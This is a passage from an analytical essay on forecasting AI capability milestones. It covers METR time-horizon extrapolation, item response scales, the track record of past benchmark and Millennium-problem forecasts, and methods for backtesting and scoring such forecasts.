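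Misestimating the length of the target task can cause a larger error. The 200 hours must be the time that METR's contractors would take, starting without any knowledge of the project. On a small set of METR's own software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and that the AI agents' results matched the contractors' times. If 200 hours is a maintainer's estimate, the task is 1,000 to 3,600 hours long on METR's scale, and the predicted solve date is 8 to 15 months later.

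Nguyen and Fithian's October re-analysis tests the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve shared by all systems. Their fuller version, based on item response theory, also lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and accounts for similarity between repeated runs of one system. The new estimates predicted held-out results better overall than the shared-slope version of METR's curve. Difficulty rose almost linearly apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, so the re-analysis gives no reason to change the 200-hour calculation. However, it can't confirm that the line continues past 30 hours. If a 200-hour project needs something that no shorter task tests, such as keeping a large design consistent for weeks, the first solve would come later than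 calculated.

The doubling time is more certain. A 10% change in it moves the date by only about a month and a half over four doublings, and none of ErnestScribbler's checks changed it by that much. It could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. The long tasks would then look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would really be growing faster than the plot shows. This has not been tested, but ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

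### Ability scales without human times

Item response theory doesn't require human completion times. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies it across many benchmarks without them, and BRIDGE uses them only to convert its difficulty scale into hours. BRIDGE's doubling time of about six months is closer to METR's long-run figure than to METR's recent ones.

These scales are easier to extend when a suite runs out of hard tasks. Evaluators can add new ones and link them to the old tasks through any system that has attempted both sets, without having to time people on month-long tasks. The drawback, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, is that a score on Epoch's index is harder to interpret than a number of hours.

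For dating a first solve there is a worse problem. The forecaster needs the difficulty $b$ of a task that every system has failed, and failures alone can't supply it. The likelihood of a string of failures keeps rising as $b$ increases, so the best-fitting difficulty is infinite. The failures set only a lower bound. Six failed runs by a system of ability $\theta$ are compatible with a success rate of up to 39%, so at 95% confidence they show only that

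$$b\ge\theta+\frac{0.43}{a},$$

where $a$ is the slope. That is barely harder than a task the system would solve half the time. An upper limit has to come from somewhere else, such as partial scores, the difficulty of similar tasks that systems have solved, or an estimate of human time. Human time therefore remains useful even to a forecaster who prefers an item response scale, because it is one of the few things anyone can estimate about a task before a system solves it.

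Ability scales are better for checking whether the trend is changing. METR used one to estimate the 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. If the horizon's doubling time now halved from 3.6 to 1.8 months, the forecast from the 40-hour starting point would move from May to January 2027. But the 3.6-month figure already includes systems released since October 2025, so halving it would probably count some of the acceleration twice.

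### Work that is hard to score

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Most jobs have neither, so the benchmark trend may give dates that are too early for them.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the sharpest version of this criticism, comparing extrapolated METR horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimates METR horizons from the models' scores on Epoch's index. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon for the same model and 41 times Google's. Naam also finds that a projected frontier horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes.

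If a 33-fold gap stayed constant, AI would reach a 200-hour horizon on ordinary research work about five doublings after reaching it on benchmark work. That is 18 months at the faster rate and nearly three years at the slower one. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did.

Other evidence also shows a gap. Epoch AI tried six models, including the two at the top of its index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) explains in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. METR's November update included open-ended tasks. Models designed evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

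Naam lists three replies from critics: Epoch's index may be a poor basis for the comparison, Anthropic's models may be well ahead of those in the data, and some of the internal tasks may be impossible. Impossible tasks could explain a good deal of the gap. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with the usual slope, the 94% horizon is one-fifth of the 80% horizon, so the impossible tasks would produce a fivefold gap without any weakness in the AI. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, no system could have an 80% horizon.

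An 80% horizon is also the wrong figure for a first solve, which needs only occasional success. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents, without human help, completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. Their 50% horizon on that work is therefore probably about two or three hours. A benchmark horizon of about 40 hours is very roughly 10 to 20 times as long, which is still more than three doublings.

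The same data suggest that a task's length is a weak guide to its difficulty in this kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days can be within reach while many much shorter ones are not, which helps reconcile the low averages with the claim in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its systems could carry out well-defined research tasks of that length.

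It is harder to tell whether AI is also improving more slowly at messy work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than expected from their length, but performance rose at a similar rate on the messier and less messy halves. This is evidence that the delay on messy tasks is constant rather than growing, although even the messier half had automatic scoring and the study ended in early 2025. Naam's contrary evidence covers only four months. In METR's evaluation-design tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. That is progress, but two verbal grades don't give a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

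A forecaster should therefore use the benchmark trend for tasks with automatic grading, and add a delay of at least a year, with wide uncertainty, for tasks whose success depends on expert judgement. FFmpeg is in the first group. The agent can run the original program any number of times and compare the results with its own, which gives it even clearer feedback than many of METR's tasks do.

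## How past forecasts of AI benchmarks turned out

Extending a trend means choosing a growth rate and a range around it. Since 2021, several groups have published such choices before anyone knew the results. Most of them predicted a benchmark's best score on a fixed date, but errors measured in time are more useful for forecasting a first solve. If forecasters expected 50% in 2025 and a model reached it in 2022, their date was three years too late.

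### The forecasts of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest that asked professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each of the next four years. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) gives the first results. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the record was 6.9%, and the forecasters predicted it would be 12.7% in June 2022. It reached 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the best model scored about 68%. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. Scores on a video recognition benchmark rose somewhat faster than predicted, and scores on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests image classifiers on deliberately altered pictures, rose somewhat more slowly, but both stayed within the intervals.

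In 2021, the forecasters expected MATH scores to pass 50% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. Scores passed 50% three years earlier than that.

The 50.3% came from Google's Minerva model, whose result appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7% and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high, so the central estimate alone is weak evidence of how good the forecasters were. The bigger fault was the range, which allowed almost no chance of a jump. Jumps of this size had happened before. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, a language test, had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

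The contest's website also limited how wide a forecast could be, but that limit doesn't seem to fully explain the error. Steinhardt had paid a second group, Samotsvety, to forecast MATH scores in 2026 without the limit, and they gave only about a 25% chance to scores above 50.3%, even with four more years of progress.

The next round of forecasts was much more accurate. Steinhardt made personal forecasts in July 2022, after seeing Minerva's result, and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The MATH result also fell within the paid forecasters' range, but they missed MMLU badly for the second year running.

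The largest test from this period is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", generalists with strong track records. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

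| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold level by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| MATH score reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) score reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |

All of these forecasts were underestimates, but the four results aren't independent, because largely the same models produced them. General pessimism about technology doesn't seem to explain the errors, since the same tournament's forecasts for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 were too high. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes (superforecasters) and 0.60 million (experts), and the actual figure was 0.01 million.

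### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024, no leading model solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the research-level problems, expected that AI would be unable to solve them for several years at least. He thought that in the near term, the only realistic way to solve them without an expert was for a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, to work with AI and algebra software.

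| Date | Best score on Tiers 1–3 |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | under 2% |
| December 2024 | about 25% (OpenAI's own test of o3) |
| October 2025 | 29% |
| December 2025 | 40.7% |
| Early 2026 | 50% |
| Mid-2026 | 87% (corrected problems) |

The last figure is for Claude Fable 5 and comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. On Tier 4, Epoch AI found that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in October 2025. By September 2026, less than two years after the forecast of "several years at least", GPT-6 Astra had solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

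The order of progress was also unexpected. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had said that the FrontierMath problems seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from Olympiad problems. Yet o3 solved about a quarter of FrontierMath seven months before any AI reached gold level at the Olympiad. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* offers a plausible reason by noting that FrontierMath uses only problems whose answer is a number or another short expression. The Olympiad asks for proofs. A problem that is harder for people can therefore be easier for AI, because a model can sometimes find the right number by an informal argument that would earn few marks as a proof.

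In October 2025, when the best single run had scored 29%, Epoch AI projected a score of 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. Whether that came true depends on which version of the benchmark counts. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the original problems, but Epoch's later review flagged about a third of them for fatal errors. If the review was right, even a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%, so 70% may never have been reachable. On the corrected version, Claude Fable 5 scored well above 70%. That result came between the correction on 12 June and OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6, around the end of the forecast period. I think the projection was roughly right about AI progress but didn't account for the errors in the benchmark.

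In early 2025, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam was 8% without tools, and Phan and colleagues wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of the year. Leading models ended 2025 near 50% with tools and below it without them. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, the leading models scored between 57% and 65% with tools, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% with tools for Claude Fable 5.2. Part of the rise from 8% therefore comes from allowing tools. "Plausibly" isn't a probability, so nobody can say whether the forecast was a miss, but the predicted date was if anything slightly too early.

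### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked its readers to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the 421 responses. Most respondents were fairly junior people in AI, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and between 127 and 149 gave valid ones for each benchmark.

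| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

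The average of the last column is 81%, almost exactly what well-calibrated forecasters would get. Epoch revised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publishing, so that row may be slightly off. Five benchmarks in one year is a small sample, and another jump like Minerva's could have pushed all five outcomes above the forecasts. But these results are still the best evidence that people can forecast AI benchmarks a year ahead.

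Survey respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is some evidence that luck doesn't fully explain the respondents' accuracy, even though they expected faster progress than most people did and 2025 happened to be fast.

Forecasts of outcomes other than benchmark results were worse. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it. Respondents overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

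### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record was then about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra added a few hours because progress might recently have sped up.

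Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of 12 hours in February. It solved 14 of the 19 tasks in METR's suite that would take a person more than eight hours, at least some of the time. On 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative and guessed that the time horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year, if it could still be measured.

The latest reported figure, about a work week for GPT-6 Astra, comes from METR's newer suite. If a work week means 40 hours, this is at Cotra's original 80th percentile and well below the March revision. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the final figure for the year could be higher. As of early December, the January median was too low by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than one doubling, or roughly three months of progress. The March revision looks like an overcorrection. Neither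 error is large, given that the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 alone ran from 5 to 66 hours.

### Open mathematical problems

The first solve of an open problem is unambiguous because nobody had solved it before. When Epoch AI launched its Open Problems benchmark with 14 problems in early 2026, it thought AI would probably "soon" solve problems that no human had solved, but it gave no date or probability. The first attempts weren't promising. GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve the warm-up versions, which had known solutions, but on the real problems they sometimes identified the question as open and stopped trying.

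In March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro solved one, a question about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). According to Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs*, Will Brian, who contributed the problem, had said beforehand that five to ten mathematicians had seriously tried it, that an expert would need one to three months, and that the chance it could be solved as stated was 95% to 99%. When Epoch gave other models four runs each, three solved it once or twice. Three slightly older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, never did, although four failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 53%.

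A first solve in March 2026 is roughly what METR's trend would have suggested. The estimated one to three months of work is about 170 to 500 hours. The longest measured horizon at the time was 12 hours, but the middle version of the logistic curve puts the 5% horizon 30 times longer, at 360 hours, which is within that range. I wouldn't make much of this, since METR's tasks are mostly software and Epoch says that mathematicians generally thought their own time estimates might be no better than noise.

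In July, Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark because, in hindsight, it judged that the problem didn't meet the minimum bar for notability. That may be a fair judgement, but the problem still belongs in a forecaster's record, as do the others Epoch has withdrawn.

*FrontierMath Erdős* also soon became outdated as a guide to what AI couldn't do. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) described AI breakthroughs on problems of this kind as "real but still fairly uncommon". GPT-6 Astra had solved five of the 68 problems after more than $220,000 of computing. Eight weeks later, people and AI systems had solved 17. Epoch's description was accurate at the time, and it had warned that the models also had to write each proof in Lean, which can be a huge amount of work. For an earlier AI result on an Erdős problem, the ordinary proof was 18 pages and the Lean version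 was 1.2 million lines. Some of the failures may therefore have come from the budget for formal proof rather than from the mathematics.

### Did anyone put a date on the Millennium problems?

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved one by 2003. In September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to a second, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November, the same day as Alpöge's Riemann proof with Claude.

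Most forecasts for the Millennium problems came from small crowds. In Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for AI first solving one of the problems, and a 26.5% chance of that happening before 2030. In a later Metaculus snapshot, from November 2025 at the earliest, 61 forecasters predicted when anyone, human or AI, would solve the next one. Their median was September 2031, and the middle half of their distribution ran from October 2028 to February 2036. For the Riemann hypothesis, the median was December 2059.

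The proof came 33 years before that median. Forecasters had evidently moved to an earlier date by the autumn, since *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier they still expected it in 2035. The forecast for the next Millennium problem also missed, but less badly. Its lower quartile was later than September 2026, so the crowd gave a solution by then less than a 25% chance.

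Play-money markets on Manifold gave different probabilities that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2029. *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31% in an undated snapshot. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also gave 31% for 2025 to 2029, while a nearly identical market gave 55%. Assuming a constant hazard rate over those five years, these figures imply about a 12% and a 24% chance of a solve by early September 2026. Forecasters with numbers like these should have been surprised, but only moderately.

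The worst forecast came from the simplest survival model, with a constant hazard rate. One trader on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* counted one solution in 500 cumulative years of work on the problems and calculated a 9% chance of any solution before 2030, by anyone. That rate came from a period when only humans were trying to solve them.

In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and it didn't happen. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came 14 months after that deadline, so a forecaster can infer little about the year after next from a correct near-zero forecast for this year.

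Several of these questions may stay open for a while despite the proofs. The Metaculus question about AI requires the system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, and Alpöge's prompting may mean the first condition isn't met. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* gave a 3% chance of an official prize announcement before 2027, and that could easily be right even though a machine has already checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

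Even people who followed the field closely were surprised. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) calls the announcement a "huge surprise", even though OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts only six weeks before. At a dinner the night before the news, someone asked Aaronson (2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*) whether AI would still need several more years to prove the hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

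### Tasks that lasted longer than expected

The best-known test on which AI made little progress for years is the first ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019. The solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it, which most people find fairly easy. According to ARC Prize, language models went from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, while they improved greatly at nearly everything else. In December 2024, o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI now reports a score of 98.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

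Anyone who predicted in 2020 that larger language models would soon solve ARC-AGI would have been wrong for four years, while predicting in mid-2024 that scores would stay flat would have been wrong within six months. Progress was much faster on the third version of the test, ARC-AGI-3. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that every leading system scored below 1% when the test launched in 2026. Astra solved nearly all of it in September.

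Some dated forecasts were too early, including one for adversarial CIFAR-10, though these get less attention. The AI Digest survey's forecast for SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Epoch doubted that faulty tasks were to blame, because other studies had put the error rate at 5–10%. A month later, OpenAI's audit found that at least 82 of the 500 tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those tests, the highest possible score would have been 83.6%, below the forecast. Models do sometimes pass faulty tests (87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one model), so 83.6% wasn't a strict limit. Still, I think faulty tasks explain most of this miss.

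Some forecasts for FrontierMath also expected progress too soon. In May 2025, Epoch's analyst wrote that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of that year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. The score reached 40.7%. Many survey respondents also forecast too high, but by less. Their median was about 30% below the eventual outcome before OpenAI announced o3's result, and about 10% above it afterwards.

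### Why early solves are easier to remember

Tasks solved earlier than forecast get more news coverage than tasks that remain unsolved past their forecast date. A collection of famous misses will therefore contain mostly underestimates of AI progress, even if forecasters are unbiased.

Censoring is another, less obvious problem. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 tasks a constant hazard and a median of five years to a first solve, and is exactly right. After two years, about 24 of the tasks will have been solved, all at least three years before their median dates. Someone who looked only at solved tasks would conclude that the forecaster's dates were always far too late. The right check is to compare the number of tasks solved with the number expected by then, and here both are about 24.

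The Riemann forecast is open to this objection. Its median was 2059, so by 2026 events could have shown it to be too late but not too early. The Olympiad and MATH questions are better evidence because they had fixed deadlines, so forecasters would have been scored whether progress was fast or slow.

The tournament's results were less dramatic across all 38 resolved questions, which covered subjects from bioweapons to renewable energy, than on the AI questions alone. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median forecasts were much more accurate than individual ones, but they didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

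Among forecasts of benchmark scores with a fixed date, underestimates outnumber overestimates, though by less than the headlines suggest. Steinhardt's two rounds and the AI Digest survey contain 11 such forecasts, taking Steinhardt's own forecasts for 2023. Six were too low (MATH and MMLU in 2022, video recognition, MMLU in 2023, Cybench and OSWorld), three were too high (adversarial CIFAR-10, MATH in 2023 and SWE-bench Verified), and two were about right. The large errors were nearly all underestimates. I think forecasters in this field need a longer early tail more than an earlier median.

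### What caused the errors

New training methods probably caused the largest forecasting errors. Minerva's developers trained a language model further on 26 billion tokens of mathematical material, and the record on MATH rose sevenfold in a day. OpenAI's o3 belonged to the first generation of models trained to reason at length before answering, and it raised the top FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% within weeks of the benchmark's launch. It also beat ARC-AGI in the same month. Trend lines fitted to earlier models did not predict either jump. Forecasters can't tell when the next such method will arrive, but they can assign it a probability for each year, and they should expect it to raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

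The effect of reasoning models is hard to separate from the effect of using more computing during an attempt, because reasoning models benefit most from the extra computing. Some of o3's advantage on FrontierMath came from reasoning far longer than ordinary users' settings allowed. The Navier–Stokes solution is the extreme case. Live Science reported in September that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years. A forecast based on what a model does with $300 will miss solutions like this, even if it estimates the model's ability well.

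Some benchmarks were solved through better elicitation, without a new model. The clearest example is ARC-AGI-3, where preserving Astra's reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 99.9%. Rules about tools made a similar difference in the MATH forecasts. The official result for June 2023 was 69.6%, without a calculator, but in a paper published that August, GPT-4 scored 84.3% when it could write and run code. A forecaster who leaves the rule about tools vague can therefore be off by about 15 points even if they judge AI's abilities correctly.

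People misjudged difficulty in both directions, usually because they asked how hard a task was for a human. On OSWorld, cautious respondents thought models would struggle to read the screen, but a model can do much of the benchmark without the graphical interface. FrontierMath's problem levels poorly predicted what models could solve. As late as July 2026, Epoch AI noted that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had applied known techniques. Nobody knew how far those techniques could go, so this didn't show that the most famous problems would stay unsolved for years.

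Some errors came from the forecasting process rather than from views about AI progress. The AI Digest respondents whose Cybench forecasts were too low often did not extrapolate the trend, or assumed that developers would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. For revenue, the survey supplied a starting figure that was four months old. With the correct figure, threefold annual growth would have given $19.2 billion, still well short of the actual $30.4 billion.

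Steinhardt's 2023 review is the most careful breakdown of a single forecast error. A year earlier, Steinhardt had listed ways MATH scores might improve and guessed that some would work out, for a total gain of about 14 points. The actual gain was about 18. Most of the listed improvements happened, as did an unlisted one, training on more data. Another improvement, worth about 10 points, didn't count because it broke the contest's rules on training data. A forecaster who lists possible improvements for FFmpeg (a longer run, a better scaffold, several agents working together, a stronger model) should probably expect most of them to happen and allow for one that nobody has thought of.

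## Testing the models on past benchmarks

The forecasters of 2021 and 2025 made their predictions before the results existed, but someone who fits a model today already knows that reasoning models arrived in late 2024. A backtest is meant to remove this advantage.

### How to run a fair backtest

The forecaster picks a cutoff date, discards everything published after it, fits the model, writes down the forecast, and scores it against later results. They then move the cutoff forward and repeat. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) compares 24 forecasting methods on business data using a typical design, with eight cutoffs three months apart and a six-month forecast from each. Because the forecast periods overlap, eight cutoffs give fewer than eight independent tests.

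Discarding later information takes care. Epoch AI regraded FrontierMath's Tier 4 in January 2026, which turned some 2025 failures into successes, but a backtest with a cutoff at the end of 2025 has to use the scores available then. It also has to include every benchmark that existed at the cutoff, even those that developers later abandoned.

A backtest also needs a simple baseline. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested 19 open models on 12 datasets of dated questions. Predicting that a model would score the same on next year's questions as on this year's gave about a third less error than predicting the average of all its past scores. The models stayed fixed while the questions got newer, so the result doesn't measure how fast AI improves, but the latest value is a sensible baseline for any score forecast. For a first solve, the equivalent baseline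 is to predict that an unsolved task will stay unsolved, which is usually right over short periods.

### Scoring forecasts when some tasks stay unsolved

The Brier score suits a fixed horizon, such as 12 months after the cutoff. If $p_i$ is the forecast chance that task $i$ is solved by then, and $y_i$ is 1 if it was and 0 if it wasn't, the score for $n$ tasks is

$$B=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

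Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives three tasks chances of 80%, 30% and 10% of being solved, and AI solves only the first two, the score is $(0.04+0.49+0.01)/3=0.18$. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

The Brier score depends only on whether a task was solved within the 12 months, but the log score also depends on when. A task solved at time $t$ contributes $\ln[h(t)S(t)]$, the log of the forecast's probability density at that date. A task still unsolved at time $c$ contributes $\ln S(c)$. If we know only that a task was solved between $a$ and $b$, it contributes $\ln[S(a)-S(b)]$. These contributions are added up across tasks, and a higher total is better.

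For example, two forecasters assume different constant hazards for two tasks. AI solves one at month 10, and the other is still open at month 20.

| Hazard per month | Solved at month 10 | Open at month 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $\ln 0.05-0.5=-3.50$ | −1.00 | −4.50 |
| 0.10 | $\ln 0.10-1.0=-3.30$ | −2.00 | −5.30 |

The higher hazard looks better on the solved task alone, but including the unsolved task reverses the ranking. A backtest that drops unsolved tasks will therefore favor forecasts that are too early.

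Both scores are *proper*, meaning forecasters get the best expected result by stating their real beliefs. Informative censoring distorts both scores. Costa asks that dated AI forecasts include a frozen backtest that uses either proper scores or a check of how often the intervals contain the outcome.

The choice of score can also change which method ranks first. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of AI forecasters in simulated worlds, the same models ranked differently on yes-or-no questions than on numerical ones. For first solves, the log score penalizes overconfidence much more than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, the log score for that question is minus infinity, while the Brier score is only 1.

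### Published backtests of AI forecasts

Most published backtests forecast benchmark scores. None of those described here forecasts when AI will first solve individual tasks.

The most detailed test is in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). They compared methods that predict benchmark scores directly from release date or training compute with methods that first predict a general measure of ability, then use it to predict the score. The data came from six question-answering and reasoning benchmarks. They sorted 38 models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

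| Intermediate measure | Error predicting from training compute | Error predicting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Chatbot Arena rating, from users' votes between pairs of answers | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Main common factor in other benchmark scores | 0.105 | 0.082 |

These are root-mean-square errors for the best models at each time, on a scale where 1 is a perfect benchmark score. The best method was off by about 8 percentage points. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so forecasts a year or more ahead would probably have larger errors.

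Pimpale and colleagues then made real forecasts for January 2026, using the release date and Chatbot Arena rating. With the best available scaffolds, they predicted 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench. The AI Digest survey's year-end results were 80.9% and 82%, so the first forecast was 6 points too high and the second 16 points too low. They also expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which was easy to hit because it spans almost eight years. The survey recorded 1.13 at the end of 2025, a year before their central date, though possibly with a different set-up.

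*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extrapolated RE-Bench scores to a stricter threshold of 1.5 and estimated that it would be reached in 2026. The calculation required a guess at the highest possible score, and changing that guess by 0.25 moved the date by about half a year. This sensitivity is common when a threshold is near a benchmark's ceiling.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight trend curves on four measures of ability, refitting each curve as new models came out and scoring it mainly on how well it predicted the next six months. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three measures, including METR's time horizon, and a single straight line predicted best on the fourth. The comparison helps show which curves describe progress, but it favors the separate lines, because the test periods start as early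 as January 2024, when no forecaster could have known to treat reasoning models separately.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports a harder test of item response methods. Its model of ability was frozen at the start of September 2024, a cutoff chosen because reasoning models were about to appear, and it slightly underestimated progress over the next year. The small error is encouraging, but it concerns a general ability score built from many benchmarks, and a small error in ability can move the predicted date for a particular task by months.

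*BRIDGE* estimates the difficulty of individual tasks, which is closer to what is needed to forecast a first solve. The paper randomly deleted 70% of the results, and the difficulty estimates still had a correlation of 0.94 with the originals. But random deletion removes both old and new results, whereas a forecaster lacks all the results from future models. *BRIDGE* also excluded the Cybench tasks that every model had failed, which are the ones a first-solve forecast is about, because their difficulty estimates were unreliable.

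One way around this is to estimate difficulty from the task itself. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) uses features of coding tasks, including the problem statement, the tests and the reference solution, to predict which agents will succeed on tasks that weren't used to fit the model. A forecaster could combine its difficulty estimates with a trend in agents' ability to forecast dates, which the paper doesn't do.

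*Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning* (Erdil and Sevilla, 2023) covered 1,552 record improvements on 435 machine learning benchmarks. Its model predicted better than assuming no further improvement. The benchmarks averaged fewer than four improvements each, too few to show much about how improvements shrink over time.

The closest test of event forecasts comes from electronics. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) forecast large advances in 204 measures of component performance, such as memory speed. Adding 20 indicators of products and competition to a model that used only the history of the best performance didn't improve the forecasts. AI may be different, but this result is a good reason to test a simple model before adding covariates.

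A curve can fit past scores well without passing a backtest. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for instance, fits three curves to each benchmark's best score so far and selects one by a criterion that penalises extra parameters. This helps describe past scores, but the selected curve could predict the next year's scores badly.

### The lifetimes of ten benchmarks

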